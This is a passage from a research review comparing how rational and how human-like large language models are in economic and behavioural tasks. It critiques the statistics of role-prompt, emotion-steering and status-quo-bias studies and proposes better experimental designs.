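Bini and colleagues offer two conjectures about why preferences and beliefs differ. Training with human feedback, which rewards replies that people approve of, may teach models human preferences. Larger models trained on more data may be better at finding the correct answers to belief questions. Bini and colleagues can't test the first conjecture with their results, because all twelve models had been trained with human feedback.

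Testing it requires comparing the same model before and after such training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) does this for three families of open models, using nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 people in hundreds of psychological experiments. As with Centaur, the score was the probability a model gave to people's actual responses. Post-training, which covers everything developers do to turn a text predictor into an assistant, nearly always made the predictions worse. Training to follow instructions lowered the fit by 0.11 standard deviations on average and training to reason step by step by 0.14, both small effects.

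The loss grew in newer models. For Alibaba's Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the versions without post-training kept getting better at predicting people. If heavier use of feedback were making models more human-like, one would expect the loss to shrink. A narrower range of answers can't fully explain the loss, because post-trained models were also worse at naming the response a person would choose.

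Shapira and colleagues found that approval-trained models led on lotteries, which are preference questions, and this gives the conjecture some support. They also cite a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues, in which training to follow instructions introduced biases that the original models lacked. But they attribute their own lottery result to people being fairly rational in simple settings. In one-shot games, both the trained models' predictions and people's choices were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The same models also predicted the first round of longer games better, but lost their advantage as the players began to react to each other.

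Human feedback may make models better at predicting people where people are nearly rational. Bini and colleagues' conjecture requires a different effect, that feedback makes models violate expected utility theory in the way that people do. The conjecture remains open because no one has tested their sixteen questions on the same models before and after feedback, but it looks wrong as a general account of human-likeness. Binz and colleagues report that training does not have to make models less human-like. Extra training on human choices improved Centaur's fit by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen.

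### Gambling tasks with feedback

More recent studies measure how close a model comes to the best possible performance and how much it resembles people, without assigning each answer to a single category. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave psychological tests to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and to 360 people, 120 per test.

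In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards. Two decks pay more per card but lose money in the long run because of occasional penalties, and the player must discover this by trial and error. All five models chose the two good decks significantly more often than people did, and four of them came close to well-known strategies for this kind of problem. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from the two good decks, while each model favoured one of them. Li and colleagues fitted a standard learning model to the choices and found that all five language models relied more on accumulated past results than people did, and chose the best-looking deck more consistently.

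In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player knows how many of ten boxes are red and how many are blue, and bets on the colour of the one that hides a coin. The models almost always chose the more common colour, but people often did not when the split was 6 to 4. Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek scored higher than people, GPT-4o scored about the same, and Gemini scored lower.

The size of the bets shows how much the score depends on attitudes to risk. People bet about 25% of their points when the odds were weakest and much more when they were better, while o4-mini and DeepSeek bet around 90% whatever the odds. Betting as much as possible on the more common colour maximises average winnings, because that colour is always more likely to win. But a player whose utility is the logarithm of her points should bet a share of 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning, which is 20% when the split is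 6 to 4 and 80% when it is 9 to 1. By this standard, people's cautious bets at weak odds were quite sensible, even though their choices of colour were not. Gemini mostly bet under 30%, even at better odds, so it was further than people from maximising average winnings, and it didn't bet as they did either.

### Judging unfamiliar games

A model's answers can also become more rational and more human-like at the same time. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, used 121 variants of noughts and crosses, most of them new, such as one requiring four in a row on a 4-by-9 board. More than 450 people, about 20 per game, judged how likely each player was to win without playing the games themselves. Each model judged each game 20 times.

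For 78 of the games, Collins and colleagues could work out or estimate the result of perfect play. They measured agreement by R², the share of the variation in one set of judgments that another accounts for:

| Judge | R² with perfect play |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning in writing first | 0.38 |
| o1 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.62 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |

From GPT-4 to o1 and o3, the models' judgments came closer both to perfect play and to people's judgments. From o3 to GPT-5, they moved even closer to perfect play but further from people's judgments. Whether a researcher finds a positive or negative relation between the two properties can therefore depend on which models they test.

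Collins and colleagues also varied how much o3 and GPT-5 reasoned before answering. This changed how close the models' judgments came to perfect play but had little effect on their overall agreement with people, which looks like separability under intervention. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers call this part of their work exploratory and did not test whether the change in agreement was small enough to ignore. Judgments of single games can also change a lot while overall agreement stays stable. In one game, the players need three in a row on a 4 by 4 board, and the first player can't win diagonally. On a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the first player) to 1 (a certain win), people's average judgment was −0.08, while GPT-5's rose from −0.26 with little reasoning to 1.00 with a lot.

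When Collins and colleagues changed one word of the instructions, asking the models to assume that both players played "optimally" instead of "reasonably", the judgments of o1, o3 and GPT-5 all became less like people's. o3's judgments also came much closer to perfect play, reaching about the same level as GPT-5's, but those of o1 and GPT-5 became hardly more rational.

### Playing against opponents

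In games with opponents, the rational move depends on what the others do. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied rock-paper-scissors, where the Nash equilibrium is to choose at random. A random player can't be exploited, but wins only a third of the time even against a predictable opponent. The opponents were 15 simple programs whose patterns an attentive player could exploit, such as usually playing whatever beats the other player's last move.

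Wang and colleagues compared existing data from 411 people with new games played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Each game lasted 300 rounds, and each model played against each program 20 times. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they spotted the programs' patterns sooner and could exploit two fairly complex programs that people could not. GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study of older models, in which GPT-3.5 played a similar game no better than chance and GPT-4 played worse than people.

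They then used an automated search to find short computer programs that predicted each player's moves. The program that best described people predicted each of the four models significantly less well than the programs found for those models, and the models' programs were worse at predicting people. The program for people tracked only how often the opponent had made each move, while the Gemini programs also tracked which move tended to follow which. These programs describe behaviour and may not match what happens inside a person or a model, but they suggest that GPT OSS 120B was neither more successful than people nor much like them.

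Beauty-contest games show even more clearly why opponents matter. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If everyone picks at random, the average is about 50 and the winning number is about 33. If everyone expects this, they pick 33 and the winning number becomes 22. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the Nash equilibrium.

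Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, reports a study in which Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues gave 16 versions of this game to Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of GPT-4o, with 50 answers per model and version:

| Target | People's average | Models' averages | Best number against those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average | about 27 | 2.00 (Llama), 12.72 (Claude) | about 13.5 |
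| Two thirds of the average | 36.73 | 2.80 to 22.24 | about 24.5 |

The last column is the people's average multiplied by the target fraction, which is the winning number in a large group. Llama's choice was closest to the equilibrium, so by that measure it was the most rational player. But Claude would have come much closer to winning against people, because Llama's choice is right only if everyone else reasons just as far. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for models in behavioural science, handles this well by scoring models against records of real people's play.

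In the two-player version, where the target is two thirds of the average, picking 0 is never worse than picking another number, whatever the opponent picks. If the players pick a and b, the target is (a + b)/3, which is below the midpoint between them, so the lower number always wins. The models picked low numbers, but Alekseenko and colleagues found no case in which a model correctly explained why 0 is never a worse choice. An answer close to the rational one therefore doesn't guarantee that the model understands why it is rational.

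Alekseenko and colleagues also tested Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The smallest often picked numbers as high as people's or higher, while the largest picked numbers much closer to the equilibrium of 0. Answers approached the equilibrium as model size increased, and beyond a certain size this necessarily took them further from people's answers.

### When the two properties rise together

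The results for games have a simple explanation. Suppose most people answer 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly:

| Model | Correct answers | Answers that match most people's |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | about 50 | about 50 |
| Knows what people know and makes the same mistakes | 80 | 100 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 80 |

A model that improves from the first row to the second becomes both more accurate and more human-like. To become more accurate still, it has to disagree with people where they are wrong. Among the OpenAI models that Collins and colleagues tested, agreement with people peaked at o3, and o3's R² with perfect play was also the closest to that of people. The questions that Bini and colleagues chose have no stage where accuracy and human-likeness rise together, because people tend to get all of them wrong.

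Preference questions are different because a model can't get better at them by learning facts alone. Whether newer models become more or less human-like probably depends more on how developers train them, and the negative relation in Bini and colleagues' results partly reflects their exclusive scheme. Across all these studies, the two properties change in almost every combination:

| Change | Rationality | Human-likeness |
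|---|---|---|
| Older to newer models, preference questions | falls | rises |
| Older to newer models, belief questions | rises | falls |
| Smaller to larger models, preference questions | falls | uncertain |
| GPT-4 to o3, judging games | rises | rises |
| o3 to GPT-5, judging games | rises | falls |
| Different amounts of reasoning, o3 and GPT-5 | changes | changes little |
| "Optimally" instead of "reasonably", o1 and GPT-5 | changes little | falls |

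The correlation between rationality and human-likeness can therefore be positive or negative. It tends to be positive among models that are worse than people at a task and negative among models that are better. On preference questions, it also depends on which choices the researcher calls rational. As models improve, they should outperform people on more tasks, so a positive correlation found in weak models does not reliably predict one in strong models.

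## What happens when a model is told to be a rational or an ordinary investor

To test whether a prompt can change one property and leave the other alone, researchers have to vary the prompt for the same model rather than compare different models. Bini and colleagues did this by adding one sentence to the start of their prompts. In one version, they told the model to see itself as a rational investor who follows the "expected utility" framework. In the other, they told it to think of itself as "a real-world retail investor who makes economic and financial decisions", meaning an ordinary person investing her own money. All twelve models answered each of the sixteen questions 100 times with each version.

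The table gives the average changes in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the change in "other" answers needed for the three changes to sum to zero:

| Role prompt | Questions | Rational | Human-like | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational investor | preference | +4.3 (1.7) | −4.1 (2.1) | −0.2 |
| Rational investor | belief | +3.3 (1.9) | −0.7 (2.4) | −2.6 |
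| Retail investor | preference | −3.9 (1.9) | +1.5 (2.5) | +2.4 |
| Retail investor | belief | −0.2 (1.8) | +0.8 (2.0) | −0.6 |

The last column is approximate because Bini and colleagues estimated the rational and human-like changes in separate regressions. Their estimates that don't adjust for differences between models imply almost the same figures.

All these effects are small, as Bini and colleagues acknowledge. On preference questions, the rational-investor prompt increased rational answers by about four in every hundred and reduced human-like answers by about the same number. The weaker result on belief questions may partly reflect the prompt's wording, because expected utility is a rule for choosing between options and doesn't help a model judge, for example, which hospital records more days with mostly boys.

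In two of the results, only rationality appears to change. On belief questions, the rational-investor prompt raised the rational share by 3.3 points but lowered the human-like share by only 0.7, so most of the new rational answers seem to have replaced "other" ones. On preference questions, the retail-investor prompt lowered the rational share by 3.9 points but raised the human-like share by only 1.5. Taken at face value, telling a model to be an ordinary investor made it less rational but not much more human-like on these questions.

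Bini and colleagues instead write that the rational-investor prompt makes answers both more rational and less human-like on both kinds of question, but the 0.7-point fall on belief questions is far from significant. Their figures are too uncertain to support either reading of the belief result.

### Whether the human-like share stayed the same

The 95% interval for the retail-investor prompt's effect on human-like answers to preference questions runs from −3.4 to +6.4 points. The data are therefore compatible with no change in these answers, and also with a rise of 3.9 points, which would have occurred if every lost rational answer had become human-like.

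The belief result has the same problem. The interval for the change in human-like answers runs from −5.4 to +4.0, which includes the fall of 3.3 points that would fully offset the rise in rational answers. The interval for the change in rational answers runs from −0.5 to +7.0. Both intervals include zero, so the prompt may not have changed either property.

The retail-investor prompt significantly changed the rational share and did not significantly change the human-like share, but this does not show that it affected one more than the other. *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006), by Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern, explains why. Gelman's blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives an example with two identical experiments, one with a p-value of 0.005 and the other with a p-value of 0.2. Most researchers would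 call the first result strong evidence and ignore the second. But the estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, so they differ by only 1.5 standard errors. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each estimate, so the difference is only about 1.1 times its own standard error. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

For the role prompts, the relevant question is whether the fall in one share was larger than the rise in the other. Because the three shares sum to one, this is the same as asking whether the "other" share changed. The standard error of that change is

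SE(O)² = SE(R)² + SE(H)² + 2r × SE(R) × SE(H),

where R and H stand for the changes in the rational and human-like shares, and r is the correlation between the two estimates. For the retail-investor prompt on preference questions, the "other" share rose by about 2.4 points. Its standard error would be 3.1 if r were 0, 2.3 if r were −0.5, and 1.1 if r were −0.9. The rise is therefore significant only if r is below about −0.89. A strong negative correlation is plausible, since an answer that stops being rational often becomes human-like, so the rise in "other" answers may be real. Bini and colleagues could find out by running the same regression with "other" as the outcome.

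Even a significant rise in "other" answers would show only that the swap was incomplete. To show that human-likeness stayed the same, the whole interval for the change has to lie within a negligible margin. The 10-point margin that Chandramouli and Gernand use is too wide here because it contains both the interval for human-like answers (−3.4 to +6.4) and the interval for the fall in rational answers (−7.6 to −0.2), so by that standard the prompt changed neither property.

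### Few questions and unanimous answers

These intervals, like those for model age and size, are probably too narrow, because Bini and colleagues cluster the standard errors by question and have only six preference questions and ten belief questions. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied researchers, lists designs with about 12 or fewer clusters among the cases of particular concern.

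A common correction uses a multiplier from the t distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are clusters. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.57 for six questions and 2.26 for ten:

| Effect | Usual 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rational investor, preference: rational | +1.0 to +7.6 | −0.1 to +8.7 |
| Rational investor, preference: human-like | −8.2 to +0.1 | −9.4 to +1.3 |
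| Rational investor, belief: rational | −0.5 to +7.0 | −1.0 to +7.5 |
| Rational investor, belief: human-like | −5.4 to +4.0 | −6.1 to +4.8 |
| Retail investor, preference: rational | −7.6 to −0.2 | −8.8 to +1.0 |
| Retail investor, preference: human-like | −3.4 to +6.4 | −4.9 to +7.9 |

Every corrected interval includes zero. The rational-investor prompt's effect on preference questions narrowly misses significance, and rounding in the published standard error could change that result. The retail-investor prompt's effect on rational answers, which is half of the case for separability, is much further from significance. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) warns that even the corrected method can be unreliable with few clusters. It describes an alternative, the wild cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly simulating new data from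 the fitted regression.

The problem is worse because the models' answers vary little. With the original prompt, all 100 answers got the same label in 18 of the 24 combinations of large benchmark model and preference question. If the other eight models are similar, a new prompt will often change either none of a model's answers to a question or nearly all of them. Twelve models and six questions make 72 combinations, so a complete switch in one combination moves the average by 1.4 percentage points. The retail-investor prompt's effects could therefore come from just three combinations in which the answers switched from rational, to human-like in one and to "other" in two. They could also come from many smaller shifts, and separate results for each combination would show which explanation is right.

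Some combinations also had no room to change in the expected direction. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions rationally with the original prompt, so the rational-investor prompt could not make its answers more rational or less human-like. Its results pull both averages towards zero but provide no evidence about whether rational and human-like answers can be separated. On questions with only two possible answers, such as the $110/$100 bet, any valid answer that isn't rational must be human-like.

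When a model's answers are unanimous, a prompt may also change its probabilities without noticeably changing those answers. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives the rational option a probability of 0.99, and the retail-investor prompt lowers this to 0.90. At the temperature of 0.5 that Bini and colleagues used, the probability falls only from 0.9999 to 0.988. The prompt has made the model ten times as likely to choose the other option at temperature 1, but that option would probably appear only once or twice in 100 answers at temperature 0.5. Researchers can detect such changes by recording the probabilities directly, if the model's provider makes them available.

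### Why longer prompts did worse

Bini and colleagues also tried two longer prompts on three of the preference questions: the two wealth problems, the $110/$100 bet and the probability-weighting question. Both prompts began with the rational-investor sentence. One then set out a four-step procedure:

1. List the levels of total wealth that each option could lead to.
2. Work out the utility of each level, using a function that makes the chooser risk-averse.
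3. Weight each utility by its probability.
4. Add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

The other prompt added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory*, which GPT-4o had written, and told the model to avoid the mistakes it described. Bini and colleagues compared both longer prompts with the rational-investor sentence alone:

| Prompt | Compared with | Rational | Human-like |
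|---|---|---|---|
| Rational-investor sentence | original prompt | +4.0 (0.7) | −2.7 (1.2) |
| Sentence and four-step procedure | sentence alone | −9.9 (7.4) | +8.7 (8.7) |
| Sentence and summary of prospect theory | sentence alone | −28.7 (5.2) | +20.4 (10.6) |

The procedure had no significant effect, and Bini and colleagues call it ineffective. But the interval for its effect on rational answers runs from −24 to +5 points, so it may well have reduced them.

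The reply template may have prevented the procedure from helping. It puts the choice first, limits the explanation to under 50 words and allows no other comment. These models wrote their replies in order, without working through the problem beforehand. If Bini and colleagues kept the template, each model had to state its choice before writing any of the four steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models fail to benefit from calculating expected utility.

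The procedure can also lead to an answer that Bini and colleagues label human-like. It tells the model to count existing wealth, but the $110/$100 question doesn't say how much the chooser owns. Suppose her utility is the logarithm of her wealth W. She should accept the bet if

½ ln(W + 110) + ½ ln(W − 100) > ln W,

which simplifies to W > 1,100. Most people are effectively richer than this if one counts future earnings, so accepting is a reasonable standard. But a model that assumed $1,000 of wealth and followed every step correctly would turn the bet down.

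The summary of prospect theory had by far the largest effect of any prompt. It lowered the rational share by about 29 points and raised the human-like share by about 20, while "other" answers rose by 8 or 9 points. With only three questions, the corrected multiplier for the intervals is 4.30. The interval for the change in rational answers runs from −51 to −6 points, so the prompt probably made the models less rational. The interval for human-like answers runs from −25 to +66, which is so wide that it gives almost no evidence about whether the two properties moved together.

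Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information made it harder for the models to answer rationally. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, offer evidence for a different explanation, which is that models copy the human behaviour they read about even when the text calls it a bias. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B a scientific review of loss aversion, then asked whether they would accept various even bets to win $6 or lose a stated amount. From the largest loss that a model accepted and the smallest it refused, they estimated λ, the weight it gave to losses relative to gains:

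| Review | λ reported for people | GPT-4o, abstract only | GPT-4o, full paper | Qwen, abstract only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues (2024) | 1.96 | 1.79 | 1.52 | 1.17 |
| Yechiam and Zeif (2025) | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

The content of the text seems to have mattered more than its length, at least for GPT-4o. With no review to read, its λ was 1.09. Of the two full papers, only the one that reported strong loss aversion made GPT-4o more loss-averse, and it had a smaller effect than its own abstract. Qwen's answers changed much less.

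In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told both models about invented results in which most people either rejected a 50-50 bet to win $6 or lose $5, or accepted a 50-50 bet to win or lose $6. Both models' answers shifted towards the behaviour described, by about the same amount whether the report covered 43 people or 10,583. Since the small sample is much weaker evidence about people in general, this looks more like copying than learning from evidence.

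Copying explains the rise in human-like answers better than overload does, but the two experiments gave the models different instructions. Yechiam and Tarabeih told them to answer using only the information provided, which practically invites them to follow it, whereas Bini and colleagues told them to avoid the behaviour described. A direct test would compare the summary of prospect theory with an unrelated text of the same length and with a false summary in which people always follow expected utility. All three texts should make the models less rational if overload is the cause, but the false summary should not if the models are copying.

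The warning itself may explain some of the "other" answers. The summary lists both risk aversion over gains and risk-seeking over losses as departures from expected utility theory. A model that avoided both on the wealth problems would gamble on the gain and take the sure loss, which Bini and colleagues label "other". Their rational answer, taking the sure option both times, includes risk aversion over gains, which the summary lists as a departure. The probability-weighting question has the same problem. A model that followed the summary's warning against buying lottery tickets and insurance would take the sure $5 but gamble on the loss, which also counts as "other".

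### Confidence and reasoning type

Bini and colleagues tried to explain the effects of the one-sentence prompts with a mediation analysis, which asks whether a cause works through some intermediate step. They considered two possible steps on the preference questions, using the models' own reports. One was whether the model gave a confidence level above 0.9, and the other was whether it classed its reasoning as analytical instead of intuitive. These are the changes in percentage points:

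| Outcome | Rational investor | Retail investor |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.9 | +6.6 | −6.0 |
| Analytical reasoning reported | +11.4 | −8.0 |
| Rational answers | +4.3 | −3.9 |
| Rational answers, adjusted for both reports | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Human-like answers | −4.1 | +1.5 |
| Human-like answers, adjusted for both reports | +0.4 | −1.8 |

In the data for the rational-investor prompt, answers that a model classed as analytical were 40 percentage points more likely to be rational, other things equal. 11.4% of answers changed class, and multiplying that share by 40 points gives 4.6 points, about the prompt's whole effect on rational answers. Bini and colleagues conclude that role prompts work by changing confidence and reasoning type.

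This is hard to accept because the template has the model write its choice before its confidence level and reasoning type, so neither report can have caused the choice. The reports could still reflect something inside the model that also shaped the choice. But after picking the cautious option twice, the model may label its reasoning analytical because that description fits the answer. A prompt that mentions the expected utility framework could also make the model more likely to report analysis, whether or not it did any.

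Differences between questions could also explain most of the 40-point gap. The regressions adjust for differences between models but not between questions. If the answers to some questions are easy to calculate, models may both answer those questions rationally and call their reasoning analytical, even if the reported reasoning type has no influence on the answer.

The reports also seem to vary too little in some models to explain anything. The regression for reasoning type under the rational-investor prompt has exactly 1,200 fewer answers than the main regression. One model gives 1,200 answers to six questions with two prompts, and this kind of regression has to drop a model whose outcome never varies, so one model probably reported the same reasoning type every time. The confidence regression is missing about two models' worth of answers, and the retail-investor version about three. Any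 effect of the prompts on those models' choices must have worked in some other way.

Researchers could test the explanation better by randomly assigning each call to a template that asks for the calculation either before or after the choice. If the rational-investor prompt works through analytical reasoning, it should have a larger effect when the calculation comes first.

### A test that could settle the question

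A decisive experiment would analyse all three labels together. One option is a multinomial logit, a regression for outcomes with several categories. It gives label k a probability of

P(k) = exp(aₖ + bₖT) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ + bⱼT),

where T is 1 with the role prompt and 0 without it, and the sum covers all three labels. The predicted changes in the three shares then sum to zero automatically. However, this regression behaves badly when a model gives the same answer every time, because no finite coefficient fits a probability of exactly 0 or 1. A simpler method is to calculate the change in each share for every question, average over questions, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions.

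The researchers should also decide in advance how small a change in human-likeness they would ignore. The margin has to be well below the change in rationality that they hope to find. If they expect the rational share to move by at least 4 points, a margin of 2 points is reasonable, and they could agree on these rules:

| 95% interval, rational share | 95% interval, human-like share | Conclusion |
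|---|---|---|
| entirely more than 2 points from zero | entirely within 2 points of zero | only rationality moved |
| entirely within 2 points of zero | entirely more than 2 points from zero | only human-likeness moved |
| entirely more than 2 points from zero | entirely more than 2 points from zero | both moved |
| entirely within 2 points of zero | entirely within 2 points of zero | neither moved noticeably |
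| any other combination | any other combination | undecided |

By these rules, both role prompts are undecided on both kinds of question.

A margin of 2 points requires many more questions. With six questions, the standard error for human-like answers under the retail-investor prompt was 2.5 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 36. Even then, the interval would fit inside the margin only if the estimate were exactly zero. If the true change is zero, an 80% chance of the interval fitting would require about 100 questions, assuming they vary as much as the original six. Asking each question 1,000 times instead of 100 would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between questions.

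The questions should be new, so that models can't recognise them from training data, and each should have at least three possible answers. A sample of people should answer them too. Researchers could run a pilot and leave out questions that the models already answer unanimously. They could also include some questions that most people get right, so that readers can apply a crossed scheme to the same answers.

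Each role also needs several wordings, because one sentence about a rational investor can't represent every way of asking for rational answers. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on models as consumers, describes the evidence that models are economically rational as highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. A neutral version, such as "think of yourself as an investor", would show how much of the effect comes from having any role at all. In a rough comparison using Bini and colleagues' figures for preference questions, rational answers were about 8 points more common with the rational-investor prompt than with the retail-investor prompt, and human-like answers were about 6 points less common.

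Finally, the experiment should use current models and report the results for each one. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so a role prompt can influence the calculation as well as the choice. They may also answer the easier belief questions correctly every time, which would leave a rational-investor prompt nothing to improve. If a prompt made some models more human-like and others less so, the average change could stay within 2 points of zero even though every model had changed.

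## Prompts that ask for emotion, human behaviour or self-interest

The investor prompts changed answers too little to show whether rationality and human-likeness can change independently. Other researchers have caused much larger changes by telling a model to act afraid, telling it to be biased, or disguising a game about sharing money as a currency trade. These experiments help answer the question only if they measure both properties, and most measure one much better than the other.

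### Testing the axioms

Tak and colleagues wrote a set of questions for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms:

| Axiom | What the model does | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | chooses between two options, such as $100 today and $105 tomorrow, then again with the order swapped | refusing to compare them, or changing its choice with the order |
| Transitivity | compares three options in pairs, including moral choices such as whether to tell a lie that saves a life | preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
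| Continuity | chooses between a sure $20 and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and otherwise $10, as p rises from 0 to 100% | switching back and forth |
| Independence | chooses between two options, then between lotteries that mix each one with the same third option | reversing its preference |

Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not. When models chose between a gamble and a sure gain without reasoning, their choices often barely depended on the gamble's average payoff, but Qwen3-4B came close to maximising its average winnings when it reasoned first.

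However, the continuity questions don't fully test continuity. Someone who refused every lottery that might pay only $10 would pass, because she would switch just once, when p reached 100%. She would violate the axiom, though, because she would prefer a certain $20 to any lottery with a chance of paying $10. The continuity and independence questions also include an instruction to maximise money, so they partly test whether the model can calculate an average.

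Reasoning also didn't stop Qwen3-4B from giving prices that were neither rational nor human-like. For small goods such as mugs and notebooks, it would pay up to $7.89 on average to buy an item but would accept $5.17 to sell it. A trader could therefore sell the model an item and buy it back for an average profit of up to $2.72. People usually show the opposite pattern, called the endowment effect, and ask more for something they own than they would pay for it.

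### Adding fear

Tak and colleagues added emotions in two ways. The first was a prompt telling the model to pretend to be a person who feels, for example, afraid. The second changed the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text. The researchers used activations from emotional and neutral sentences to find a direction v that separates the two. While the model wrote its answer, they replaced the activations h in certain layers with

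h + βv/‖v‖,

where β sets the strength of the emotion.

The two methods led to very different reasoning. Qwen3-8B chose $100 today over $105 tomorrow under both, but with the fear prompt it worked out what a frightened person would do, while with altered activations it wrote that it was shaking and repeatedly strayed from the question.

These are the effects of fear on Qwen3-4B, where ρ is the exponent in the utility function u(x) = x^ρ and a lower ρ means more aversion to risk:

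| Measure | No emotion | Fear prompt | Fear through activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling instead of taking a sure gain | usually when the gamble pays more on average | almost never | less often, but more as the payoff improves |
| ρ | about 1 | lower, but unstable | falls from about 0.95 to 0.8 as β rises |
| Loss aversion, λ | about 1 | no estimate at medium strength, because the model rejected every bet | rises to about 1.5 |

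Both methods lowered axiom compliance only modestly, and stronger emotions lowered it more. Even a prompt for mild fear almost eliminated gambling. Fear also makes people choose more safely, so these results could be evidence that a prompt can make a model more human-like with little loss of consistency, but Tak and colleagues call the effect an exaggerated version of the human one. They compared its direction with human studies but not its size, so they can't say how exaggerated it was.

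The small size of the loss in consistency is not very surprising, because refusing every gamble in this test is perfectly consistent. The gambles paid at most 15% more on average than the sure amount. One of the best offered a 70% chance of about $164 instead of a sure $100. A chooser whose utility is the square root of the money won gets 10 from the sure amount and about 9 from the gamble. She would refuse every gamble in the test, as would anyone with a ρ below about 0.7. The fear prompt may therefore have changed the model's attitude to risk without making its choices less coherent.

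The bets used to measure loss aversion also covered a narrow range. Each offered an even chance of winning $5 to $14 or losing $5 to $14. If amounts and probabilities count at face value, someone with a λ of 2.25, the median that Tversky and Kahneman reported, would accept only 4 of the 100 possible bets. Someone with a λ of 1 would accept at least 45. The model that rejected every bet was therefore closer to Tversky and Kahneman's typical participant than the model with no emotion, even if its response to fear was far stronger than a person's. But if people's λ is about 1.07, as Yechiam and Zeif found, the model with no emotion was closer.

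It also isn't clear how much the fear prompt reduced consistency, because Tak and colleagues averaged the axiom scores over anger, joy, sadness and fear. They used different questions to measure axiom compliance and gambling, so a model could give consistent answers to the axiom questions, some of which state a goal, but inconsistent answers to gambles with no stated goal.

Altering activations gives better evidence of a human-like shift than prompting does, because the model still responded to payoffs, but the effects were smaller and less reliable. Altering Qwen3-4B's activations towards sadness seems to have made its choices both more human-like and more rational. It became less averse to unknown odds, as sad people do, and this brought its choices closer to expected utility theory. The sadness prompt made it more averse. Neither method always matched people. For example, anger makes people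 less willing to support welfare recipients, but it often made the models more willing.

### Asking for human behaviour

A more direct approach is to tell the model to answer as a person would. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, by Stephen Pilli and Vivek Nallur, tests this with status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an existing arrangement. A chatbot asked 1,100 people to make one of three choices: how to split a road safety budget, whether to hold a moderate-risk or high-risk investment, or which of two colleges to work for. For some participants, one of the options was the existing arrangement. About half had a demanding conversation with the chatbot first, which did not significantly change the bias.

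Pilli and Nallur then gave GPT-4.1 each participant's demographic details and conversation, and asked it to make the same choice. They used three levels of instruction. At level 1, they told the model only that it was a participant in a research study. At level 2, they told it that it was a human participant and should answer naturally. At level 3, they told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases" and to avoid overthinking.

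The table gives the size of the bias as Cohen's h. The second column of figures is recalculated from the numbers of people who chose each option:

| Choice, conversation | People, published | People, recalculated | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, simple | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Budget, demanding | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 2.78 |
| Investment, simple | 0.08 | 1.09 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
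| Investment, demanding | 0.04 | 1.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.76 |
| College, simple | 0.46 | 0.35 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |
| College, demanding | 0.58 | 0.30 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.63 |

The two columns for people differ because the published figures appear to compare the wrong shares. Status quo bias is the difference in how often people choose the same option when it is the status quo and when it isn't. After the simple conversation, people chose the moderate-risk investment 74% of the time when they already had it and 22% of the time when they had the high-risk one, which gives an h of 1.09. The published figure appears to compare that 74% with the 78% of people who kept the high-risk investment when they already had it. This gives an h of about 0.09, and Pilli and Nallur conclude that there was no bias. Comparing the shares this way reproduces all six published figures for people to within about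 0.02.

This matters because Pilli and Nallur count the strong investment bias at level 3 as a false positive. If the counts are right, people did have this bias, and the answers at levels 1 and 2 did not reproduce it. The bias at level 3 was still much stronger than in people. On average across the six rows, level 2 is slightly closer to people than level 1, and level 3 is the furthest away, whichever column one uses for the human results.

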